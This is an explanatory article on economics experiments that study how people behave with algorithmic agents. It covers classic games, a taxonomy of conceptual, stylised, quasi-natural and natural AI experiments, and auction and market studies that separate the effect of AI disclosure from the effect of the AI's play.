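# Experiments on how AI agents change human behaviour in markets and firms

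## What an economic experiment with an algorithmic agent is

In economics, an AI experiment studies how people behave when they deal with an algorithmic agent, a program that makes or carries out choices in a setting with people. The program can be a one-line rule ("buy whenever the price is below 10") or a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Alekseev and Strobel (2026), in *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, define the field by its aim of understanding how interaction with such agents, or their mere presence, affects human behaviour and outcomes in organisations and markets. Designs range from hypothetical interactions, in written scenarios that only mention AI, to commercial systems in use inside a company. The definition excludes experiments in which programs interact only with other programs.

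### Sharing money with a person or a program

In a simple economic experiment, one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say. A researcher can then replace the receiver with a program, keep the sums the same, and check whether the divider chooses differently. Economists have made this comparison many times, including von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (2023), with online participants in the United States. Each divider made 30 choices, each between two fixed splits, one of which was better for the divider.

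The version with a human receiver is the control, or baseline. Each altered version is a treatment, and the gap between a treatment and the control measures the effect of the alteration, provided the two differ in only one respect. This is harder to arrange when a program replaces the person, because the experimenter must also decide what happens to the program's earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues therefore wrote five machine versions. In four of them, the receiver's earnings went to the programmer, went to an uninvolved participant, stayed with the machine, or went to nobody. In the fifth, the instructions didn't say what happened to the earnings. The person who collects the money, if there is one, is the beneficiary.

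The researchers assigned participants to versions at random. If people had picked their own partner, those who picked a program might have been stingier from the start, and a gap in giving could have reflected that difference rather than the effect of the partner. Random assignment spreads stingy and generous people roughly evenly across versions, and does so more reliably in larger groups. Each participant also played only one game in one version, so experience with one could not affect behaviour in another.

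Real payment also matters. One of the 30 rounds, drawn by lot at the end, determined what people earned, which gave them a reason to take every round seriously. In a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, University of Iowa students in the divider's role gave away more when the money was imaginary, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that rebuilds classic experiments for simulated participants. A study that uses hypothetical sums may therefore overstate how kindly people treat programs.

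Many researchers also preregister their studies by filing their hypotheses and planned analysis with a public registry before they collect any data. Without such a record, someone with dozens of possible comparisons could report the one that happened to look striking. The online experiment *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) was preregistered on the site AsPredicted. It then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned half to have their choice predicted by an AI and half by a spinning wheel.

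### The games and markets

Economists designed most of the tasks in this field for people, well before any of them included a chatbot. Each task has a benchmark, the choice that a player who cared only about their own money would make, and people often depart from it. The human averages given below for several games come from *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which uses 119,147 choices from a platform on which teachers run economic games. The players were mostly university students.

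The **dictator game** is the division task just described. A player with $100 who gives $30 keeps $70, and the receiver must accept the $30. A purely self-interested player would give nothing, but the students gave $25.70 on average.

**Ultimatum game.** A proposer offers a responder part of $100, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Turning down $10 therefore costs the responder $10 and the proposer $90. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) is the usual reference for the game. A self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, but the students wanted at least $34.90 on average, and proposers offered $44.10. A program can easily take the proposer's role. In *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan*, a brain-imaging study, participants hear that an offer comes from a stranger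 or from a computer whose winnings go back to the laboratory.

**Trust game.** Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe designed this game to study trust between strangers (*Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 1995). In the common setup, described in EconPort's *Investment Game*, two players start with $10 each. The first can pass money to the second, the experimenter triples the amount passed, and the second decides how much to send back. If the first player passes all $10, the second has $40, and returning $20 leaves each with twice what they started with. A selfish second player would return nothing, so a selfish first player who foresees this passes nothing. In the original experiment, 55 of 60 first players sent money.

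In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) pairs people with a chatbot in this game. Each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the cooperator gets 0. A point is worth 8 pence. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting (37 rather than 30 if the other cooperates, 17 rather than 0 if the other defects), but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

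Repeating the game can make cooperation the selfish choice too. In the same experiment, every round has an 80% chance of leading to another, so a match lasts five rounds on average. If the partner cooperates until the other player defects, and defects from then on, steady cooperation earns an average of 5 × 30 = 150 points. Defecting at once earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later round, for an average of 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Cooperation is therefore better only for a player who expects that kind of partner, and replacing a person with a program may well change that expectation.

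**Public goods game.** Four players get $20 each and decide how much to put into a common project. Each player then receives half the total contributed, whether or not they put anything in. If all four put in everything, each ends with $40. If one puts in nothing and the others put in everything, that player ends with $50 and the others with $30. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the player who gave it, so a self-interested player would contribute nothing. The students put in $8.90 on average.

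**Laboratory asset market.** Participants trade units of an asset over a known number of periods, and each unit pays a dividend at the end of every period. If the dividend averages 10 cents and five periods remain, a unit's fundamental value is 50 cents, the average total a holder would collect by keeping it. A buyer who pays 80 cents loses 30 cents on average unless someone else buys the unit for more. In all-human markets, prices typically rise well above the fundamental value and then crash near the end.

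**Price-setting game.** Participants act as firms selling the same product. Suppose there are two firms, each unit costs $6 to make, and customers will buy ten units in total from the cheaper firm at any price up to $10. If both firms charge $10, each sells five units and makes a $20 profit. If one cuts its price to $9, it sells all ten units and makes $30, while the other makes nothing. This incentive to undercut pushes the price towards cost, which is the competitive level. If firms keep prices above that level without any agreement or communication, economists call it tacit collusion. In some experiments, firms choose quantities instead of prices and face a similar conflict between joint profit and their own.

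### Why economists run these studies

Programs now fill many of the roles that these tasks imitate. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, describe pricing algorithms that advise managers or directly set some firms' prices, trading algorithms in financial markets, and "sniping" programs that place bids in the last moments of an online auction. Employers use algorithms in recruitment, and chatbots built on language models negotiate and give financial advice.

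It is hard to measure the programs' effects by watching markets after they arrive, because firms choose whether and when to adopt them. A retailer that buys pricing software may be larger than its neighbours or may expect demand to rise, so its prices might have gone up anyway. In an experiment, the researcher randomly assigns who faces the program, which removes that explanation. This control makes the setting less realistic. A student trading for a few pounds may not behave like a fund manager, so researchers need further evidence to establish external validity, the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings, times and systems.

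### AI behaviour, human response and outcome

A headline such as "AI makes people less cooperative" or "algorithms raise prices" may be based on measurements of how the program behaves, how people behave because of it, or the outcome they produce together. These three can move in different directions.

A hypothetical example using the prisoner's dilemma above illustrates this. Suppose that people paired with each other cooperate half of the time, independently of what the partner does. A pair then earns an average of 42 points per round, or 21 per player. Suppose also that people cooperate only 30% of the time when paired with a program that always cooperates. The pair's total still rises slightly, to 43.9 points, because the program cooperates more than a human partner would. The person gets 34.9 of these points and the program 9. Whether this is an improvement depends on who receives the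 program's 9 points. A researcher who reported only the total would miss the fall in human cooperation, while reporting only that fall would suggest that the outcome had got worse.

Tsvetkova and colleagues add that group outcomes can change even when no person's behaviour does. If people do not know that programs are among them and behave as before, the market outcome still changes because the programs act differently from people. People also treat machines differently from other people, and merely suspecting that a machine is present can change how they act towards one another.

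People can respond both to what they learn about the other party, for instance that it is a program (an information effect), and to how it plays (an opponent effect). The dictator game isolates the information effect because the receiver does nothing, so if dividers give less to a program, its behaviour cannot be the reason. When the program does act, researchers need another way to separate the two effects. In a second game, in which the machine moved first, von Schenk and colleagues trained it on the choices of earlier human players so that it would play much as a person had.

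Alekseev and Strobel make the same distinction for financial markets. Trading programs affect prices mechanically, by trading fast and following particular strategies, and also through the beliefs of the people who trade alongside them. To study beliefs alone, some researchers told traders that programs might be in the market and then ran the session without any. This did not violate economists' norm against deceiving participants, because programs could take part in other sessions of the same experiments.

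The distinction also limits what a result can show. An opponent effect is specific to the program that produced it, since people might behave differently with a program built another way. An information effect depends less on the code than on the wording of the information and what people believe about AI at the time.

### A short history

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' judgement with a statistical formula on questions such as who would stay out of jail on parole. The clinicians did not come out ahead in any of them. Recht (2025) traces this research back to parole prediction in the 1920s and adds that the result requires few possible outcomes, machine-readable data and scoring on average performance. Meehl studied which method predicts better. The separate question of what people do when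 offered the better formula later led to research on algorithm aversion, the choice of a human's judgement over an algorithm's even though the algorithm does at least as well.

Experimental economists began using programs for a different reason. They wanted to study people, but each participant's choices depended on an opponent whom the researcher could not control. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2019) collects 90 experiments that solved this problem with computer players. David Messick used them in 1967 in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan used them in 1978 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the 1980s, researchers studying how sellers set prices replaced the buyers with programs that bought the good at any price below the value they were assigned for it. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban found a new use for the method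 in 2002. People contribute to public goods either out of concern for others or because they misunderstand the game. When everyone else in a player's group is a program, contributing helps no other person, so any contributions that remain point to confusion.

In Robert Axelrod's tournament of the 1980s, researchers submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Only programs played, so the tournament was not an AI experiment in the sense used here, but later experimenters often gave the same rule to the computer players that people faced.

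More recently, researchers have begun to study the program itself. Alekseev and Strobel find that almost half of the experimental papers covered by two broad reviews appeared from 2013 onwards, and by 2023 there were more than 160 experiments on cooperation with machines, according to von Schenk and colleagues. The older work is still useful, but March notes that few of the 90 studies he reviewed set out to learn what changes when a program replaces a person, and only 54 compared play with and without computer players. About half used programs that followed the strategy game theory prescribes, and most explained the program's behaviour to participants in detail, whereas someone haggling with a company's chatbot gets no such explanation.

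## Four types of AI experiment and how studies are sorted

Alekseev and Strobel define an AI experiment by its aim, so participants can be students playing against a one-line rule in a laboratory or customers arguing with a bank's chatbot. They include robots as AI in physical form. They leave out experiments that involve only programs, because covering those would take them too far into computer science. They sort the remaining studies into four types, partly so that researchers can notice when a finding rests on only one kind of design.

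### The decision tree

Sorting a study takes at most three questions.

A study is a **conceptual AI experiment** if the AI exists only as a label or description. Participants typically read about an imagined situation, called a vignette, and state what they would prefer. In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad and colleagues, 2018), each participant judged 13 dilemmas in which a malfunctioning self-driving car would kill either pedestrians or its own passengers. Nobody could run that study with real cars. Other researchers use descriptions to shift beliefs, for example by giving some participants a passage about new technology to read before asking which public policies they support.

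A study is a **stylised AI experiment** if it runs a program built only for the study. The program may follow a fixed rule, copy the choices of earlier participants or learn by trial and error. In a 2015 study of algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues fitted a regression to data on 115 business students. Participants then chose whether to rely on the regression's forecasts of other students' success or on their own.

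If the program had a purpose other than the experiment and people meet it in a controlled setting, the study is a quasi-natural AI experiment. For example, one research team placed participants in a room with FACE, a humanlike robot designed for uses such as autism therapy, which promised to cooperate in a game. If people instead meet such a program where they would normally use it, the study is a natural AI experiment. Examples include a voice chatbot that made sales calls to customers of a Chinese financial company, and many of the A/B tests in which technology companies show different versions of a service to randomly chosen users.

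The same system can therefore appear in two types of experiment. A laboratory experiment that uses ChatGPT is quasi-natural, whereas one that OpenAI runs on ChatGPT's own website is natural.

### Naturalness, control, feasibility and scope

Alekseev and Strobel rate a typical study of each type from one to four stars on four criteria. Naturalness is how closely the algorithm, its setting or both resemble what exists outside the study. Control is how much power the researchers have over the algorithm's features. Feasibility is how easy the study is to run, enlarge or repeat, and scope is how broad a range of questions it suits.

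| Type | Naturalness | Control | Feasibility | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 1 | n/a | 4 | 4 |
| Stylised | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quasi-natural | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Natural | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Conceptual experiments have no rating for control because they contain no algorithm to control. Among the other three types, each step up in naturalness lowers every other rating by one star. Anyone can repeat a vignette study cheaply with new participants, but repeating a company's A/B test requires access to its platform, and the result may apply only to that product. In the paper, these scores are expectations about typical studies, and individual studies will deviate from them.

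The types are not ordered by quality. Alekseev and Strobel suggest combining them, for example by first establishing a result with a real system in a quasi-natural experiment and then using a stylised program to find its cause. A researcher who wrote the program can change one feature and keep the others fixed, which is hard with a commercial language model.

The naturalness score combines the algorithm and its setting, so an advanced system in an artificial task can get the same score as a crude rule in a real workplace. This is a problem in some of the cases below.

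### The proxy test

The taxonomy is meant to reflect how sophisticated the AI is, but none of the three questions mentions sophistication. Alekseev and Strobel consider direct judgements of it too subjective and too dependent on technical detail to be practical, so they use a proxy, which is whether the AI was developed exclusively for a research study. An AI written for one experiment is unlikely to match a commercial-grade system, and companies are unlikely to build such a system just to run an experiment.

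They admit that the test can misclassify studies, since a research team's algorithm might later become a commercial product. They think the test's ease of use outweighs that risk.

One of their natural examples is an online tool that helped older adults in California choose a drug insurance plan. The researchers developed the tool themselves, using a scoring system from an outside company. It still counts as natural because it was also meant to help people choose their insurance, so it was not exclusively for research.

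### Comparison with field experiments

In 2004, the economists Glenn Harrison and John List proposed a four-part scheme for classifying experiments. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) restates it in terms of who takes part, in what environment, and whether they know they are being studied.

- A laboratory experiment places convenient participants, usually students, in a constructed environment, and they know that it is a study.
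- An artefactual field experiment keeps the constructed environment but recruits people from the market of interest, such as professional bidders for a study of auctions.
- A framed field experiment also makes the tasks and stakes real, though participants still know about the study.
- A natural field experiment observes people in their everyday activities without their knowledge.

None of these distinctions concerns an algorithm, so a study needs to be classified under both schemes. Alekseev and Strobel make a similar point with the example of a correspondence study, in which researchers send fictional CVs to recruiters and count the replies. The study is conceptual if the CVs differ in whether the applicant has experience writing prompts for language models, and natural if the researchers compare recruiters who are known to screen applicants with algorithms against recruiters who are not.

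They took the word "natural" from the older scheme and write that natural AI experiments are also natural field experiments. This is true only when participants don't know about the study. If a firm tests an assistant on employees who know they are being studied, the trial meets every condition in the decision tree but is a framed field experiment in List's terms. The difference can affect the result because, as List argues, people who know they are being watched care more about how their choices look and less about income or convenience.

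The names are also easy to confuse with "natural experiment", a study in which researchers don't assign the treatment and rely on variation that happened anyway. In a quasi-natural AI experiment, researchers still control the setting. "Quasi" means only that people use a real system outside the place where it is normally used.

Evidence suggests that design differences of this kind affect results. List cites a 2023 project in which Huber and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of participants to different research designs, all testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The variation in results between designs was about 1.6 times the average sampling error, which comes from studying a limited number of people. An average across unlike designs could therefore describe none of them well.

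### Three hard cases

Alekseev and Strobel test their own scheme on three studies that seem to belong in the wrong category.

In the first, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform, at market wages, to judge 44 job applications each. Some worked alone. Others received recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they knew how accurate theirs was. Recruiters judged more accurately with the 75% algorithm than with the 85% one. Alekseev and Strobel call the study stylised because the algorithms came from a related study and nobody intended to use them for actual hiring, though it looks natural in that professionals were doing their usual work.

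The origins of those algorithms make them a little harder to classify. In the earlier experiment, about 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict people's mathematical ability from survey data. The 85% version was the best of these programs, and the 75% version combined two middling ones. Dell'Acqua says the engineers did this "at the request of a company", which makes it less certain that the programs existed only for research. But the request was part of an experiment, so "stylised" seems the better label. The algorithm that was always right gets the same label, though it reported the correct answers instead of predicting them.

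*Higher Quality and Lower Cost from Improving Hospital Discharge Decision Making* (Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, 2015) tested a tool that recommends when to send patients home. Resident physicians and fourth-year medical students read patient charts and made discharge decisions, earning a bonus for correct ones. In one version, the tool's recommendation took effect unless the participant overrode it and explained why. Alekseev and Strobel classify the study as quasi-natural because the tool was a working statistical model, estimated from a hospital's records, that its developers intended for use on real wards. They do so although the study looks conceptual in one respect, which is that no patient's treatment depended on the participants' choices.

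This classification is convincing because Cox and colleagues considered such a test a practical and ethical requirement before using the tool with patients. In List's terms, the study is an artefactual field experiment, since it gave people from the relevant profession a constructed task. Using both labels describes the study much better than using either alone.

The third study, by Bai and colleagues, took place in warehouses run by an Alibaba subsidiary. Either a human supervisor or a computer terminal gave workers lists of items to collect. In both cases, the list was a random draw from a pool that a logistics algorithm had already generated. Workers considered the computer's assignments fairer and were more productive with them.

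The algorithm in Bai and colleagues' warehouse experiment was a random draw, which is about as simple as an algorithm can be. Alekseev and Strobel still call the experiment natural because their test is whether the company would actually use the rule. They concede that Bai and colleagues don't address this, but infer that the company would use it from the high stakes of running an experiment in a working warehouse.

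If an economist writes the same random draw for a session with students, the experiment is stylised. Two identical programs then end up in different types because of an intention that the published study may not mention. Alekseev and Strobel reply that the test is about purpose. That explains the labels, and a warehouse manager has good reason to trust the warehouse result more than the students'. But the reply weakens the original case for the test, which was that purpose stands in for sophistication. Here the test puts one of the simplest possible programs in the type that they describe as featuring sophisticated AI.

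The rule was the same for both groups of workers in this study and only the apparent source of the list differed, so the gap between the groups is close to a pure information effect. A vignette could test for the same effect, but the warehouse has the advantage that the workers' response affected their actual work.

### Language models with study-specific instructions

Language models raise a different difficulty because a researcher can adapt a general-purpose system to one experiment. Leib and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-J, a 2021 language model from the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on advice written by human participants. Other people then read the model's advice before playing a die-rolling game in which they could earn more by lying.

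Alekseev and Strobel list the experiment as quasi-natural without arguing for it separately. EleutherAI built GPT-J for other purposes, but the version whose advice participants read existed only for the study. The result of the proxy test depends on which version counts as "the AI". Counting the original model is reasonable if the goal is to capture sophistication, because the ability to write fluent text came from the original training. It is less reasonable if the goal is to capture control, because the experimenters chose the texts that shaped the advice.

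Alekseev and Strobel don't discuss a similar case, a commercial language model that bargains with participants under a prompt written for the study. A prompt changes a model less than fine-tuning does, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. So if the fine-tuned GPT-J is quasi-natural, the bargaining model must be too.

Experiments with that label can differ greatly. Suppose that a model sells a used bicycle to participants in a laboratory. In one experiment, the researcher's prompt says that the bicycle is worth $100 to the seller and that the model should get the best price it can. The model works out how to bargain, so the results depend heavily on which model it is. In another, the prompt instructs the model to ask for $200, come down by $10 after each refusal and never go below $150. Here the researcher has chosen all the prices and the model only words the offers, which a few lines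 of ordinary code could also make. Both experiments pass the proxy test in the same way, but the second is stylised in substance.

Firms also write instructions for the models they deploy, so the prompt alone doesn't make such an experiment artificial. Using a prompt from a working sales service would make a laboratory experiment more like the market, and a randomised trial with that service's real customers would be a natural AI experiment. For any of these studies, readers need to know the model's version and the full prompt. Researchers can also test several prompts that have the same aim but different wording. If people respond similarly to all of them, the result is less likely to depend on one set of instructions.

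### Whether older computer-player studies count

The definition is hard to apply to older experiments that replaced a person with a program to remove social motives. The main example is Houser and Kurzban's 2002 public goods experiment, which studied confusion and used programs only to measure it. Alekseev and Strobel define an AI experiment by its aim, so a strict reader would exclude it.

They are not that strict in practice. They base their counts of AI experiments partly on March's review, which includes Houser and Kurzban. Their stylised examples also include an assembly-line experiment in which a program replaced one worker so that the researchers could isolate social pressure between people.

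The argument for counting such studies is that they make the same comparison whatever the researcher's motive. Studies in this line usually find that people contribute about half as much when the other players are programs, which shows how people behave towards programs as well as measuring confusion. March also argues that experiments with computer players that follow the strategies game theory prescribes might be informative about AI trained by playing against itself. The program AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing only against itself, and in certain games, players who all learn by reinforcement settle on the strategies that theory predicts.

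However, researchers who wanted to remove social motives also removed features that matter in commercial AI. They fixed the programs' contributions in advance, so participants could not influence them by being generous, and no participant received the programs' earnings. A firm's bargaining agent responds to what people do and earns money for the firm. March cites a 2016 experiment by Yamakawa and Okano in which contributions rose when some participants received a program's earnings. Part of the drop in generosity may therefore come from the lack of a human beneficiary rather than from the program itself.

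Houser and Kurzban also told participants in each round what the programs would contribute before the participants chose. People in the ordinary game choose without knowing what the others will contribute, so the two versions differed in what participants knew as well as in whom they played with.

Some older studies compared sessions with people to otherwise similar sessions with programs that copied people's past choices. They are evidence about how people treat a program, provided the result is reported with a description of that program, but weak evidence about an agent that adapts and has an owner. Other studies made no such comparison. March counts 31 that used programs mainly to reduce noise, as the 1980s studies of sellers did, and 19 of these had no explicit comparison with sessions without programs. Studies without that comparison may be excellent research on sellers, but they can't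 show what the programs changed.

### Trends by type

Alekseev and Strobel also chart the number of papers of each type since 1990. All four types became more common from the 1990s. After the early 2010s, they diverged:

- Conceptual experiments peaked around the middle of the decade and then declined.
- Stylised and quasi-natural experiments dipped in the mid-2010s and have since recovered.
- Natural experiments grew steadily throughout.

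Alekseev and Strobel suggest that researchers moved away from vignettes so they could check early findings with working AI, and that natural experiments became more common as more organisations adopted AI.

These counts come from the papers in two earlier reviews, one by March and one by Chugunova and Sele, so they depend on the reviews' inclusion rules. In the 2019 version of his review, March left out experiments without strategic interaction, which excludes most vignette studies. The rise and fall in the number of conceptual experiments must therefore depend largely on the papers in Chugunova and Sele's review.

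The reviews appeared in 2021 and 2022, so they could include hardly any experiments with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. Alekseev and Strobel say language models have probably increased interest in quasi-natural experiments. This is plausible, but their chart can't confirm it, and an up-to-date count might look quite different.

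## Experiments that vary what people are told about AI

Someone who reads "your opponent is an AI" and then plays against one may react to the words (an information effect) or to the way the AI plays (an opponent effect). A firm can change how it describes a system without changing the system, so it matters which effect a study measured.

### Separating the words from the play

Suppose that an experimenter runs an auction in two versions. In one, two people knowingly bid against each other and the price averages 60 points. In the other, a person knowingly bids against a program and the price averages 45. The words and the opponent both changed, so the experimenter can't say which of them lowered the price by 15 points. That would take four groups:

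| What participants read | Opponent is a person | Opponent is a program |
|---|---|---|
| "Your opponent is a person" | 60 | 50 |
| "Your opponent is a program" | 55 | 45 |

In this invented example, reading "a program" instead of "a person" lowers the price by 5 points whoever the opponent is, and the program's play lowers it by another 10 points whatever people read. The two-group study would find the same averages of 60 and 45 if the words caused the whole fall, so that everyone who read "a person" paid 60 and everyone who read "a program" paid 45, regardless of the real opponent. It would also find them if the play caused the whole fall, so that everyone paid 60 against a person and 45 against a program, regardless of what they read.

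The effects of a bot's play and of disclosing that it is a bot can also cancel out. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran in 2019, bots got more cooperation from people than other people did, but the advantage disappeared when participants knew they were facing a bot. A comparison of known bots with known humans would have shown little difference, although the bots' play and the disclosure both affected cooperation.

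Filling in all four cells is awkward because two of them require telling participants something false. One solution is to have a program replay decisions that people made earlier, so participants can truthfully be told they face a computer even though the decisions are human. Teubner and colleagues did this in 2015 with recorded bids in a sealed-bid auction, where bidders don't react to each other. The method doesn't suit an ascending auction, because recorded bids can't respond to a rival who keeps raising.

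### A live auction with true descriptions

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, varied both the description and the opponent in a live auction, and every statement participants read was true. They recruited 1,395 UK residents through Prolific, an online panel of paid participants, and formed 1,033 pairs, some of two people and others of a person and an AI agent.

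The task was an all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay their final bids but only the higher bidder wins the prize, here 100 points. Each click raised a player's bid to 5 points above the current highest. Only the player who was behind could end the round, by conceding or by doing nothing for ten seconds. A player who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 by conceding, but only 5 if they bid 105 and win. The rival then faces the same choice, so the bidding can climb well past the value of the prize.

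Each pair played 30 rounds. Participants received £2.10 plus a penny for every 5 points of a positive final balance, and a negative balance cost them nothing. Someone with a large negative balance therefore had little to lose by continuing to bid, which may have made runaway bidding more common than it would be with real losses.

To be able to describe an AI truthfully, Ferraz and Houf trained two neural networks on about 104,000 actions by 206 human pairs. The imitating AI copied typical play, while the optimising AI gave more weight to actions that had led to higher earnings. Both acted at roughly human speed, and neither learned from the participant it faced. The description "trained to play optimally" was true of the training method, but nobody has worked out the optimal way to play this repeated auction.

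Participants read one of nine descriptions and then faced an opponent that matched it. When a description named two types, the opponent was equally likely to be either. The table gives the number of pairs, and a dash marks a combination that would have required lying to participants.

| Description | Faced a human | Faced the imitating AI | Faced the optimising AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an opponent" | 49 | 56 | 55 |
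| a human | 206 | – | – |
| an AI trained to imitate humans | – | 52 | – |
| an AI trained to play optimally | – | – | 55 |
| human or imitating AI | 28 | 59 | – |
| human or optimising AI | 27 | – | 59 |
| imitating or optimising AI | – | 54 | 55 |
| human or "AI" | 52 | 60 | 58 |
| "an AI" | – | 55 | 53 |

The gaps don't prevent a comparison, because each opponent appears under several descriptions. People who faced the imitating AI, for example, had read six different ones. Ferraz and Houf combined all of these comparisons in one regression:

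price = α + β₁·FacedImitator + β₂·FacedOptimiser + γ₁·ReadHuman + γ₂·ReadImitator + γ₃·ReadOptimiser + γ₄·ReadAI + ε

Price is the pair's average closing price over the 30 rounds. Each named term equals 1 if it is true of the pair and 0 otherwise, so a pair that read "human or optimising AI" has a 1 for both ReadHuman and ReadOptimiser. The baseline α is the price for pairs who read only "an opponent" and faced a person. The β terms are opponent effects, the γ terms are information effects, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. The model estimates the median price rather than the mean because 14.2% of pairs had average prices above the value of the prize, and these would have dominated the mean.

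The baseline price was 56.2 points. Telling pairs that their opponent was, or might be, human raised it by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 12.3). Telling them that it was, or might be, an optimising AI lowered it by 8.8 points (−15.8 to −1.8). Facing either AI agent lowered it by about 9.3 points. For a pair that read "human or optimising AI" and faced the optimising AI, the model predicts a price of 56.2 + 6.7 − 8.8 − 9.3 = 44.8 points.

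The plain label "an AI" lowered the price by 3.2 points and the imitating description raised it by 0.3, but neither effect differed detectably from zero. Ferraz and Houf conclude that the content of a description matters, not the bare distinction between human and machine. The plain label may still matter, because its p-value of 0.28 corresponds to a range of roughly −9 to +3 points, which includes an effect as large as that of the optimising description. The baseline group may also have suspected an AI without being told, in which case the label gave them little new information. That suspicion can't explain why the "optimising" and "imitating" descriptions had such different effects, so the evidence that content matters is stronger than the evidence that the plain label doesn't.

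The opponent effect changed direction during the game. Pairs that included an agent started with higher prices, with a first-round median of about 75 against 47 for two people, but fell below the human pairs by the third or fourth round. Both players finished with positive earnings in 14.9% of human pairs but only 5.1% of pairs with an agent. Some human pairs settled into an unspoken truce and took turns winning at low prices. The agents had few such truces to learn from, since both players finished with positive earnings in only 28 of the 206 training pairs. They also never conceded when they were just one step behind, so a person could beat them only by raising again while already in the lead. These results come from two particular programs, and an agent built to cooperate could well have raised joint earnings.

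In an exploratory analysis, Ferraz and Houf also looked at which bids the descriptions changed. People who read that their rival might be human made 0.6 more raises per round while already ahead, and people who read about an optimising AI made 0.7 fewer. Neither description changed how often people answered a rival's bid. Perhaps people feel more competitive against a human and think it futile to keep raising against an optimal player, but the experiment didn't test that.

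The model and schedule both call for some caution. The regression assumes that a description shifts the price equally against every opponent, and that "a human" has the same effect as "human or AI". The team also assigned descriptions by session. The session that described the opponent as definitely human ran first, because its data trained the agents, and every session that mentioned the optimising AI ran in the last block, from 19 to 22 March. That block also included sessions that didn't mention it, which reduces the concern, but differences between recruiting days could account for part of the gap.

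### Traders who expect algorithms

Beliefs are simpler to isolate in financial markets, because traders rarely know who they are trading with. In *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015) ran the standard laboratory asset market with groups of six over 15 rounds. Each unit's fundamental value started at 360 points and fell by 24 per round.

Farjam and Kirchkamp ran a trading experiment with three versions. In version A, participants knew that only people were trading. Version B also contained only people, while version C included an algorithm. Participants in B and C knew that they were in one of the two but not which. They compared A with B, where all the traders were human, so the groups differed only in whether participants thought an algorithm might be trading.

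People have different ideas of what a trading algorithm does, and the researchers wanted to narrow that range without imposing their own view. They asked 12 pilot participants how they would expect an algorithm to trade, turned the answers into a word cloud, and programmed the algorithm to match. Every participant in the main experiment saw the cloud, including those in version A. In an earlier study, Grossklags and Schmidt had told only one group about algorithms, so hearing about algorithms in general could have caused their results.

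Prices in B stayed closer to fundamental value. The researchers modelled each group's overpricing as a multiple of the average path over time, and the multiple was between 0.15 and 0.44 higher for the human-only description. They found no clear difference in the speed of trading or the size of price jumps. They suggested that people might expect algorithms to be more rational, which makes it riskier to buy an overpriced unit in the hope of reselling it, or might feel less excitement when trading against machines, but they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

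Each version had 72 men in 12 markets. Farjam and Kirchkamp recruited only men to reduce variation, so the result may not hold for women. At the end, 13 of the 72 men in version B said they thought an algorithm had been active. Farjam and Kirchkamp take this as a sign that the uncertainty had worked, but it also means that most of the men had concluded by then that they were trading only with people.

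Jacob-Leal and Hanaki (2024), in *Algorithmic trading, what if it is just an illusion?*, also studied human-only markets in which participants expected algorithms, but they specified the algorithm's strategy as either market making (continuously offering to buy and sell) or spoofing. *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, describes spoofing as placing a huge order, cancelling it quickly and trading in the opposite direction at the same time.

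When people expected spoofers, prices at first moved more slowly towards fundamental value. Expecting algorithms, especially market makers, made people's initial price forecasts less accurate. A working paper of the same title by Jacob Leal and Hanaki (2018) also found more volatile forecasts and delayed first orders.

These results go in the opposite direction from Farjam and Kirchkamp's, which may be because the algorithm was described differently. Traders have reason to keep prices sensible if they expect a rational program, and to distrust the orders on the screen if they expect a manipulator. This would fit the auction, where the descriptions "imitating" and "optimising" had different effects. But the markets also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether the description was the cause.

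### Group members who may use AI

People at work often deal with others who might have consulted a chatbot. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) tested whether this possibility changes how people behave when they aren't allowed to use AI themselves. They assigned 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool to one of three versions of the experiment. In the control version, nobody in the group could use AI. In the main treatment, the participant couldn't use AI, but other group members might. In the third version, participants could use AI themselves.

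Everyone played two games once each, in groups of four. In the public goods game, each player received 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each member of the group. In the weakest-link game, players divided 20 hours between a private and a joint project. Each player earned 20 minus their own hours on the joint project, plus 1.6 times the lowest number of joint hours in the group. If everyone chose 20, each earned 32. If one player chose 0 and the others chose 20, that player earned 20 and the others earned nothing. A player earned the most by matching the lowest choice among the others, so the best choice depended on what the player expected them to do.

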